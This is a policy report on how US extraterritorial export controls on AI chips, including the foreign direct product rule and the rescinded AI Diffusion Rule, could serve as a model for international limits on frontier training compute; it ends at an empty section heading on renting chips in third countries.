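# Extraterritorial Export Rules as a Model for International Limits on Frontier AI Training

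## What would a limit on frontier training runs need, and where does jurisdiction come in?

Export controls are laws that govern which goods may leave a country, who may receive them and for what use. The United States goes further than most countries by applying its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to certain goods even after they have left its territory. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. Under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), the EAR also apply to goods, including advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), that foreign firms make abroad with specified American technology, software or equipment. Lawyers call this extraterritorial jurisdiction, meaning that a state applies its law to people, goods or conduct outside its territory.

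Researchers and campaigners have proposed international limits on frontier training runs, which train AI models at or near the largest scale of their time. No treaty sets such a limit. Most of the detailed proposals would work through compute, meaning the chips and processing time that training uses. American export rules already influence who in the world gets those chips.

### Why chips

A government that wanted to limit AI training could target the training data, the algorithms, the finished model or the chips. The first three are information, which is easy to copy and can cross borders without going through customs, while chips are heavy, expensive and slow to make. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties, drawn from earlier work, that set compute apart. Compute is detectable because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity,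 excludable because a seller or licensing office can refuse a buyer, and quantifiable because the number of arithmetic operations in a training run roughly indicates what the model can do.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has made substantial progress in counting AI chips, though it has no legal power to demand sales records. By late 2025, according to its guide *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five biggest designers had together shipped about 20 million AI chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) added a breakdown by owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports, based on Epoch AI's data, that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips can be traced to a known company.

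### From design to data centre

The other attraction of chips is that few firms can make them. Production starts with design, in which engineers write a detailed model of the circuit and use specialised software to turn it into a physical blueprint. This takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The leading designer is Nvidia, an American company whose chips supplied over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, design their own, as does Huawei in China.

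Most of these designers own no chip factory. They send their blueprints to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, though it is building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Its machines coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, etch away the material that the pattern leaves uncovered, and repeat this layer after layer through hundreds of steps. The most complex machine projects the pattern with extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and each can weigh 165 tons.

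A processor needs very fast memory beside it to be useful for large-scale AI. Three firms make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then mounts the memory next to the processor in a single package, using a method called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Nvidia's H100, its flagship of 2022, has six memory units alongside the processor. Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale or yield, so TSMC is a bottleneck at two stages of the supply chain. An inspector could start counting before a chip exists. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates how many advanced wafers, packaging wafers and dollars' worth of memory the leading designers use each quarter.

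The supply chain widens once chips are finished, because they go into servers and then into data centres that many companies own in many countries. Most of the capacity still ends up in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone there and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's biggest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

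The United States has the leading chip designers, one of the three memory makers and most of the data centres. The lithography machines come from the Netherlands, the fabrication and packaging are mostly in Taiwan, and two of the memory makers are Korean. Because so much of the chain is abroad, American control over it also depends on the American technology that those foreign firms use, which is the basis for the FDPR. This arrangement is not permanent. Ansari warns that any scheme built on this concentration depends on factors outside its designers' control, and Huawei already has its chips made through a separate manufacturing chain, which supplied roughly 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025.

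### How big is a training run?

Most proposals state their limit in FLOP, floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, separate this total from FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip or a cluster. The total describes a training run; the speed describes the machine that might carry it out. A simple formula connects them:

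training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It always falls short of 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Suppose a developer wants to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days on H100 chips at 40% utilisation. The standard data-centre H100 peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, but that assumes the chip skips zeros, a shortcut developers seldom use in training.) At 40% utilisation, each chip delivers about 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 3.08 × 10^21 FLOP over the 7.776 million seconds in 90 days. The run therefore needs roughly 32,500 chips.

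At the H100's release price of $34,000, those chips would cost about $1.1 billion. They would draw about 33 megawatts, assuming, as Koopmanschap and Barten do, 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips. They would fill a large building with a conspicuous power supply, but would make up only about one in 600 of the AI chips that the big designers had shipped by late 2025.

A developer can use fewer chips by running them longer or faster. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 293 days. The H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so half as many chips could finish in the same time, provided utilisation doesn't fall and the model still trains well at lower precision. A rule that counts chips therefore limits training runs only loosely, unless somebody also monitors how long the chips run and what they are used for.

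There is no agreement on where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four would make training illegal above a set level, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Under the worked example's assumptions, that range corresponds to between 325 and 325,000 H100s. The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, imposes extra duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP but does not forbid them. Ansari notes that EU regulators rely on compute figures that developers report themselves.

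Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want regulators to be able to revise it quickly. Recent disclosures suggest that this is already a problem. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology-news report from IT之家, relays a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models the AI company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. McCandlish thinks a threshold at that level could miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead since June. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for most of the proposed agreements that depend on verifying compute. A reply there pointed out that the largest models could still have used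 more, since the statement covered only "most" models. Even so, with a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, the run in the worked example would use 3,250 chips and draw about 3 megawatts, making it a much smaller operation to look for.

A limit could use a measure other than compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), discusses limits based on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model compresses text before the later stages of its training. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, had suggested that AI companies adopt common limits of this kind and hold back at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This is difficult for an agreement between rival states because a company calculates the loss on its own machines, and customs officers can't determine it by inspecting a shipment. Compute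 is a worse guide to what a model can do than it used to be, but outsiders can still observe a good part of it.

### Three tasks for an enforceable limit

A limit on frontier training runs needs enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under a control regime. They derive three tasks from this: keeping new chips inside the regime, finding hidden chips, and stopping violations at monitored sites.

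For new chips, the limit would rely heavily on chokepoints in the supply chain. Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation at a monitored site. Officials would by default refuse any transfer of chips or chipmaking equipment outside the regime, and a factory whose output nobody could track would have to stop production. The authors judge this technically feasible today because so few plants exist that governments could, in the worst case, halt production altogether.

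Existing chips are harder to track than new ones. Of the 4.5 million that Epoch AI's data do not tie to a named company, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and the rest to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these but leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s in one place, they could support about thirty runs of the size in the worked example at once, though they surely are not. Satellites can detect large sites but become unreliable below about 10,000 H100s. If control over new chips holds, inspectors need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins, because no more chips will leak to them.

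Someone has to detect forbidden runs at the monitored sites and stop them. The proposed tools include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If doubt remains, the inspectors can cut the power.

Export controls belong to the task of keeping new chips inside. Three of the eight proposals include them for AI chips, and two for chip-making equipment. In these proposals, export controls are one component of a larger agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility. They leave out legal and sovereignty problems, which they concede may become obstacles before the technical limits do. They also do not work out how the United States and China would check on each other, or which countries the many inspectors in their scheme would come from.

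### Whose law, and whose inspectors?

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, things and events. It includes jurisdiction to prescribe, which is the power to make rules, and jurisdiction to enforce, which is the power to compel obedience, for instance by searching a building or seizing goods. States often make rules about conduct abroad, and many forbid their own companies to bribe foreign officials, wherever the bribe changes hands. But states have less freedom to send officers abroad to enforce such rules. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless international law specifically permits it, which in practice usually means the other state must consent.

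A claim can also be territorial or extraterritorial. When BIS requires a licence to ship chips out of California, the claim is territorial. A recent example of an extraterritorial claim is an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster summarises in a client note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company now needs an American licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, or to transfer them within one of those countries, with an exception for qualifying recipients that have American headquarters. A Malaysian seller and a Malaysian buyer can therefore need an American licence to transfer a chip made in Taiwan. The rule also requires licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China and other countries under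 an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the purpose is to close off remote access, the use of chips over a network without importing them, through data centres in third countries.

In this case the American rules apply in Kuala Lumpur, but American officials cannot enter a Malaysian data centre on their own authority to count the racks. At home, they can fine a company that has assets in the United States, prosecute its staff if they travel there, or cut the company off from further supplies. The threat of a cutoff is strong because chips are scarce. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing that new factories will take years to ease, and concludes that American leverage has grown as a result (CNAS, 2026).

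This kind of leverage can help enforce a limit by controlling new chips, which pass through a few firms that need American technology or American customers. But finding hidden chips and watching monitored sites must be done in whichever state hosts the machines, and there a domestic regulator has, as Ansari puts it, "limited reach beyond its borders". A treaty could secure access by consent, while a state acting alone has to bargain or press for it country by country, and is least likely to get it in the country it most wants to inspect.

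## How does the foreign direct product rule reach chips made and sold outside the United States?

BIS can require a licence for a chip only if the chip is "subject to the EAR", meaning within the agency's jurisdiction. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies this term to everything inside the United States and everything of American origin, wherever it is now. The term also covers foreign-made products that contain enough controlled American content or are the "direct product" of certain American technology. A chip that a British company designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan is not of American origin and may never enter the United States, so BIS's jurisdiction over it depends on American content or American technology.

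When a product falls under BIS's jurisdiction, other parts of the regulations determine whether the seller needs a licence, based on the kind of product, its destination, its buyer and its use. BIS therefore claims authority over many more chips than it requires licences for. It can also add a country to the licensing list without first extending its jurisdiction, as it did for Malaysia and four others in November 2026.

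BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, notes that policymakers wrote the act in broad terms so that agencies could interpret it broadly. Lawyers disagree about how far the act, or international law, lets BIS go.

### American parts and American tools

Under the de minimis rule, a company calculates how much of a foreign-made product's value comes from controlled American components and software. If the share is 25% or less, the EAR does not apply to the product when it is shipped to most countries. For a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10%. For some products, the EAR applies if they contain any amount of the listed American content.

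Suppose an accelerator, a chip specialised for AI work, sells for $10,000 and contains $2,000 worth of controlled American components. The share is 20%, so the de minimis rule leaves the chip outside the EAR if the buyer is in Malaysia. With $3,000 worth, it would be inside. The manufacturer could then get the chip back outside the EAR by buying some of the components from a Korean or Japanese supplier.

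The FDPR depends on how a product was designed and made, which is much harder to change than its American content. A chip with no American parts can fall under the rule if engineers used listed American software to design it, or if the factory used machines built with listed American technology. The rule sets no minimum share, so one essential machine can bring a factory's whole output of advanced AI chips under it. The accelerator with 20% American content passes the de minimis test but can still fall under the FDPR, so exporters have to check both.

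### The test in steps

Teter's *Out of Control*, a 2026 comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, breaks the FDPR into three parts: the output, the inputs, and the destination or end user. BIS has at least ten versions of the rule, which define each part differently. The advanced computing version, section 734.9(h) of the regulations, matters most for AI chips.

This version of the rule covers only products listed under certain codes on BIS's Commerce Control List, mainly 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. A simple chip for a washing machine isn't covered, even if it comes off the same production line.

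A chip can meet the rule's input requirement by either a technology route or a factory route. On the technology route, the chip must be the direct product of listed technology or software, meaning that the technology or software immediately produces it. The technology must be subject to the EAR, but it need not be American. *General Prohibition No. 3*, a list of questions that BIS drew up in 2020 to help exporters apply the Huawei version, explains that foreign technology counts if it is subject to the EAR under the de minimis or direct product rules, so one foreign product covered by the EAR can bring another under it.

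The factory route applies when the plant that made the chip, or a "major component" of that plant, is the direct product of listed American technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. BIS (2022) treats equipment involved in any stage of production as essential, so even a machine with a minor role counts. The machine can be built outside the United States, in Singapore for example, as long as it is the direct product of the listed technology. Teter says this part of the test works on a "contamination" principle and doubts that it limits the rule much.

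The rule also depends on the chip's destination. It applies if the exporter has "knowledge" that the chip is going to a covered place. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking where the chip is going. Section 734.9(h) now covers destinations anywhere in the world. It also covers certain chip designs for making a mask or a wafer, if they were developed by companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, so a Chinese firm's design file can be subject to the EAR before any chip is made.

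### How the rule grew

The first version of the foreign direct product rule dates from 1959. According to Teter, the US government wrote it for military products made overseas, and for six decades it controlled military items and satellites without much controversy. The long-standing national security version is still in force. It is narrow, applying only when the product is on the control list for national security reasons, the technology is sensitive, and the destination is in a listed group of countries.

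In 2020 the first Trump administration used the rule against a single company, Huawei. Huawei was already on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send specified items without a licence. The May 2020 version mainly covered chips that Huawei designed and foreign plants made with American equipment. Huawei could still buy other companies' standard chips, so in August BIS extended the rule to products that would go into anything Huawei made, bought or ordered, and to any transaction in which Huawei took part.

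The Huawei version has almost no output test. Teter points out that it can cover a games console or an old laptop, because the buyer's identity brings the product under the rule. BIS has since created similar versions for other organisations on the Entity List. Teter counts more than 150 Huawei affiliates, nearly 100 entities that allegedly support China's AI sector and over a dozen chip factories under these versions. A further extension to companies at least half owned by listed firms is on hold until 10 January 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

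The advanced computing version followed in October 2022. It brought back a narrow output test, for AI chips and the computers that contain them, but applied it to all of China. A companion version covered almost any chip destined for a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia soon sold China versions of its chips with slower links to other chips, which kept them just outside the control. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by dropping link speed from the definition and relying on processing performance. BIS also extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

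In December 2024, BIS created new versions of the rule for chipmaking machines, to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips in China and other places of concern. These versions go further than the factory route because they can cover a Japanese or Korean machine if it contains a chip from a plant that uses American equipment. Practically every chipmaking machine contains chips, and practically every chip plant has some American equipment, so the new versions are broad, although BIS exempted machines from several allied countries.

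The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, made the scope worldwide. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), a law firm's client note, describes the worldwide licence requirement that the rule placed on advanced AI chips. To support that requirement, BIS had to widen its jurisdiction over foreign-made chips to every destination. The same rule contained an FDPR for AI models, whose text is in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). It treated the controlled chips in a foreign data centre as the "plant" and the weights of the most heavily trained unpublished models as the product. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned. This was the closest the FDPR has come to covering a training run directly. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and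 the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster point out that the worldwide scope of section 734.9(h) survived.

The United States has therefore kept jurisdiction over the chips but dropped the universal licence requirement. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), all chips under code 3A090 have been within BIS's jurisdiction since January 2025, wherever they are made, as long as they have the required American link.

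### One accelerator from design to sale

In a hypothetical case, a British company designs an accelerator, TSMC fabricates and packages it in Taiwan, and the British company sells it to a data centre in Malaysia. No American company buys or sells it.

The calculation starts with the output test, which depends on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

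As with FLOP, a multiplication and an addition count as two operations, and the peak leaves out the shortcut of skipping zeros. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Suppose that the British accelerator peaks at 400 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 800 trillion in 8-bit:

400 × 16 = 6,400

800 × 8 = 6,400

Multiplying by bit length stops a designer from making a chip look better or worse merely by quoting its speed at a different precision. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 989 × 16, or 15,824.

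Under BIS's 2023 thresholds, a chip falls into the top category, 3A090.a, at a TPP of 4,800 or more. The accelerator is above that, so it meets the output test. The British company could slow it to 280 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 4,480, but a second threshold covers smaller, denser chips. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also falls into 3A090.a if its performance density, TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. At 600 square millimetres, the slowed accelerator would have a density of about 7.5 and would stay in the top category.

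Spreading the circuits over more than 757 square millimetres would bring the density below 5.92, but that would only move the chip into a lower category, 3A090.b, which has easier controls. To leave 3A090 by cutting speed alone, the 600-square-millimetre accelerator would have to fall below a TPP of 1,920, or 120 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about an eighth of the speed of an H100. Its density would then be below 3.2, the lower category's minimum for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400.

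The British engineers probably used design software from Synopsys or Cadence, both American companies, which can satisfy the technology route. TSMC's plant uses etching, deposition and inspection machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all based in California, which satisfies the factory route. If the engineers switched to other software, the chips would still be made with these machines, and the British company has no comparable plant available that doesn't use them.

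The destination test covers every country, so an accelerator going to Malaysia meets it and is subject to the EAR. Before it gets there, the accelerator has to make some intermediate journeys, for example from a wafer plant to a packaging plant. A licence exception that the November 2026 rule kept allows private companies to move controlled chips for development, production and storage if their final customers are outside China and the other embargoed countries. The companies must keep count of the chips entering and leaving each facility.

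Whether the final sale needs a licence depends on the buyer. The same chip is subject to the EAR in every row of this table:

| Buyer of the accelerator | Licence needed after November 2026? |
|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes |
| Qualifying American company in Malaysia | No, but the seller must report the sale |
| German company in Germany | Usually not |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany | Yes |
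| Chinese company in China | Yes |

The German subsidiary needs a licence because the requirement depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, as BIS (2026) explained in guidance last May. The German company would also need one if the seller knew that the company's data centre would give Chinese companies significant remote access.

The rules in the table could support an international limit on training, because the United States already claims jurisdiction over nearly every leading AI chip outside China and could attach new conditions to chips for Germany as easily as it did to chips for Malaysia. They are a weaker model in another respect, because the United States alone decides who is on the list and exempts its own companies from the requirement for Malaysia.

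### Chip plants have to vet their customers

In the example, TSMC makes what the British company's files describe, and it may not know how fast the finished chip will run or who is behind the customer. For years, chip plants relied on the designer's own statement that a chip was below the thresholds. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) co-written by former TSMC lawyer Fang-Wei Lin, explains how Chinese companies exploited this by ordering through intermediaries and misstating the chip's classification. TSMC-made chips reached Huawei in this way.

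BIS responded in January 2025 by reversing the assumption. It now presumes that any advanced logic chip a chip plant or outside packaging company wants to ship belongs in category 3A090.a and is for data centres. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*, this foundry due diligence rule applies to companies that perform the main steps of making circuits on a wafer, such as photolithography, etching and deposition, and to those that assemble and test chips for others. "Advanced" here means the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, which includes phone processors and many other chips that have nothing to do with AI.

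A plant can overcome the presumption if a designer that BIS has approved or authorised attests to the chip's performance. Designers in Taiwan and close American allies could initially count as authorised without applying, but have had to apply for approval since 13 April 2026. Companies headquartered in China are not eligible. Plants also had to vet their design customers with an extra form and send BIS periodic reports.

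Otherwise, the plant or an approved packaging company can attest to the number of transistors. The ceiling is between 30 and 40 billion, depending on the year of export and whether the package contains high-bandwidth memory. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and Apple's A17 Pro phone processor has 19 billion, so the count separates big AI chips from phone chips fairly well. The count is also harder to fake than a figure in a data sheet, because whoever makes or packages the chip can estimate it from the chip itself.

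The reversal means that doubt about a chip counts against the plant. Lin and co-author Harithas note that even a slow chip can be held back if nobody eligible will attest to it. They cite reports that TSMC had stopped shipping orders packaged at Chinese facilities, even facilities belonging to approved companies. They also doubt that BIS has the capacity to check the information it receives, since plants collect most of it.

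BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) further reduced the ways to overcome the presumption when the chip's designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. A designer in Singapore therefore loses some options that a British one keeps. The change may also affect South Korean firms. Chip companies had used approved packagers as a fast track for orders from designers in third countries. BIS has now largely closed that route, and 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports concern for Samsung's chip-making business and Korean packaging companies. The stated aim is to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies abroad.

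### Why foreign firms obey

The best-known penalty under the FDPR was for selling hard drives to Huawei. When the Huawei rule took effect in August 2020, only three companies made hard drives in quantity. Western Digital and Toshiba stopped selling to Huawei. Seagate said it would continue, became Huawei's sole supplier of hard drives and signed a three-year cooperation agreement with it. According to BIS's settlement order of April 2023, Seagate sold Huawei more than 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, between August 2020 and September 2021.

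Seagate made its drives in several countries, and its defence depended on which stages of manufacture count as production. It had considered only the last stage when judging whether the drives were direct products of American technology. BIS considered the whole process and found essential equipment at earlier stages, including testing equipment, that brought the drives under the rule. Seagate said it had believed its sales were legal, but it settled for $300 million, payable over five years. At the time, BIS called this the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history and put it at more than twice Seagate's estimated profit on the sales. The company also accepted audits and a suspended order that could have cut it off from American exports for five years.

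Seagate is only a partial test of power over foreign firms, though. It is legally Irish, but it runs its business from California and its shares trade in New York, so American officials already had ordinary territorial jurisdiction over much of what it did. TSMC is a better test. Huawei was its second-largest customer in 2019, with about 14% of its revenue, yet TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after the May 2020 rule and ended shipments that September, without having been fined.

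Fines probably explain little of that obedience. The statute allows civil penalties of up to a few hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. These penalties are hard to enforce against a company with no American assets or staff. Losing American technology is a more serious threat to a chip plant, because its machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from the manufacturers' engineers. Even ASML depends on its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, for the light source in its most advanced machines.

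BIS can issue a denial order, which forbids a company to take part in transactions subject to the EAR. BIS treats these orders as binding on foreign persons as well as Americans. In April 2018 it imposed one on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had broken the terms of a settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. Less than a month later, ZTE announced that its main operations had ceased. BIS lifted the order that July, after ZTE paid $1 billion, placed another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board.

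The Entity List works more slowly and is open-ended. BIS can list a company without a court ruling against it, and the company's suppliers must then apply for licences that BIS may refuse as a matter of policy. Suppliers, shippers and banks add to the pressure, because the regulations forbid anyone to sell, transport, finance or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing of a violation. A bank with a New York branch has good reason to drop a customer under suspicion well before BIS proves a violation. In the November 2026 rule, BIS said it might also respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system, as well as listing the foreign persons involved.

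The rule works best on companies that still depend on American suppliers. TSMC cannot run its plants without them, whereas Huawei lost most of its access years ago, so it has less reason to fear another listing and a strong reason to build a supply chain that avoids them. Lin and Harithas expect the controls to weaken if the American technological lead does, because the jurisdiction rests on products that other countries cannot yet replace.

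## Do these rules limit training runs, or only who may use the chips?

Officials decide whether to license a chip sale by looking at the buyer, the destination and the stated purpose. Training happens after the sale, during the years when the chip's owner or the owner's customers choose how to use it. Since January 2025, BIS has tried three times to control what people do with chips after delivery. It wrote a worldwide scheme that it never enforced, then a set of conditions on sales to China, and then a rule on renting chips over a network, which has been in force since 19 November 2026.

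### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's earlier controls on China rested on the view that even a small number of advanced chips could help a foreign military. In January 2025 it turned to large numbers of chips anywhere in the world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official version of the AI Diffusion Rule, explains why. Developers need large clusters to train the most advanced models, and BIS expected them to build clusters many times larger by the end of the decade. A government that decides where such clusters go therefore has considerable influence over where the models are developed.

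The rule divided the world into three groups. Companies from eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could generally buy chips without a licence once they had signed a certificate about how they would use them. For China and the other countries under an American arms embargo, BIS kept its "presumption of denial", under which officials normally refuse licences. Every other country, including India, Poland and Brazil, got an allocation equivalent to about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, and BIS would normally approve licences until the country reached that limit and refuse them after that. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances could have its allocation doubled.

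Both small and very large buyers could get chips outside the allocation. A company could receive about 1,700 H100s' worth of chips a year without a licence. A company that wanted far more could apply to become a "validated end user", a data-centre operator that BIS had vetted in advance. An operator from outside the allied group could start with about 40,000 H100s' worth in each country where it had approval, and build up to about 320,000 by 2027. Operators from the allied group could build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, but could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American operators also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

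In return for validated status, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), as reproduced in the document archive AGORA, required operators to meet the security standard that the US government applies to its own sensitive cloud data, and to have outside assessors certify this every year. Their server rooms could not have windows. They had to count the chips at each facility and report the totals twice a year, let BIS review their records on site, and stop depending on advanced AI chips from Chinese companies. Applicants from outside the allied group also had to explain how they would show that the chips had stayed in the approved country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

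One clause restricted training itself. A validated operator needed BIS's permission to train a model in any country outside the allied group if the model's weights were under export control. It also needed permission to rent chips to a company from outside the group for such training. Fine-tuning such a model was allowed if it used no more than a quarter of the operations in the original training run. Operators could freely sell inference, which means running a finished model. Buyers inside the allied group had to promise in their certificates that they would not rent out chips for the restricted training.

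Whether a training run needed permission depended on whether the resulting weights would be subject to export controls. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes these controls, which applied to closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with 10^26 operations or more. Sending controlled weights abroad required a licence, except for companies from the allied group that stored them securely. BIS would normally refuse licences to companies from elsewhere.

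The 10^26 FLOP threshold would have made a strange ceiling on training. A developer could escape it by publishing the weights, since BIS did not control open models and said that nothing in the operators' conditions prevented publication. The threshold could also rise, because BIS exempted any closed model trained with less compute than would be needed to match the best published model. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed some closed models from control. That is sensible for an export control, because there is little point in guarding a model when rivals can already download one as good. It is backwards for a safety limit, because the permitted size goes up as powerful models spread.

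The clause did not restrict training at home or in allied countries either. An American company could have trained a model with 10^27 FLOP in Texas, or in its own data centre in Norway, without asking BIS for permission. BIS was open about this and listed American leadership in AI among its aims. It also gave a safety reason for spreading the technology in stages, saying that officials and developers would gain "a fuller understanding of the risks posed by each generation" before the largest clusters and most advanced weights went worldwide. Partly for that reason, the rule would have delayed frontier training in most countries, but not in the leading one, the United States.

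None of this took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline BIS began to rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Industry and several partner governments had objected strongly. The text still stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026.

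The long interval left some exporters unsure, for about a year, whether they could sell AI chips to a Chinese company's European subsidiary without a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for companies headquartered in China into its own worldwide licensing section, and exporters asked whether the requirement had lapsed with the rest of the rule. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, BIS answered that it had not.

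### Selling chips to China

In January 2026 BIS published a looser policy on sales to China itself in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal. BIS had previously presumed that it would deny applications to sell advanced AI chips to China. Under the new policy, it would consider each application on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory, qualifies. The later B200 does not, because its TPP is roughly 36,000.

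To get this treatment, the seller may ship no more than half as much total computing power of each product to China and Macau as it has shipped to customers in the United States since the product went on sale there. The seller must also certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.

This cap depends on American sales, not on the size of a training run. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could apply to sell 500,000 in China. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,500 H200s for 90 days at 40% utilisation, so 500,000 could carry out fifteen such runs at once. If American customers bought more, the Chinese ceiling would rise too. The cap protects the American lead in numbers of chips, and BIS gives much the same reason for it.

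Other conditions concern the customer. The buyer must describe how it screens its clients and secures the building. It may not give remote access to military or intelligence users, or to organisations on the Entity List. The seller must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its clients may pass on model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this condition seems to stop a Chinese laboratory that rents the chips from publishing its model, which is odd because the AI Diffusion Rule deliberately left publication unrestricted.

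Before export, an independent laboratory must test a sample from every shipment and confirm that the chips perform as the seller described. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the deal. The policy also applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring them to the United States before sending them to China. If it shipped them directly from Taiwan, BIS would still presume denial.

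These tests confirm what the chip is but not how the buyer uses it, and no condition requires the buyer to report the size of a training run. A Chinese company that received 32,500 H200s under such a licence could use them for a 10^26 FLOP run, as long as its users were on the list and none of them belonged to the military.

### Renting chips in third countries

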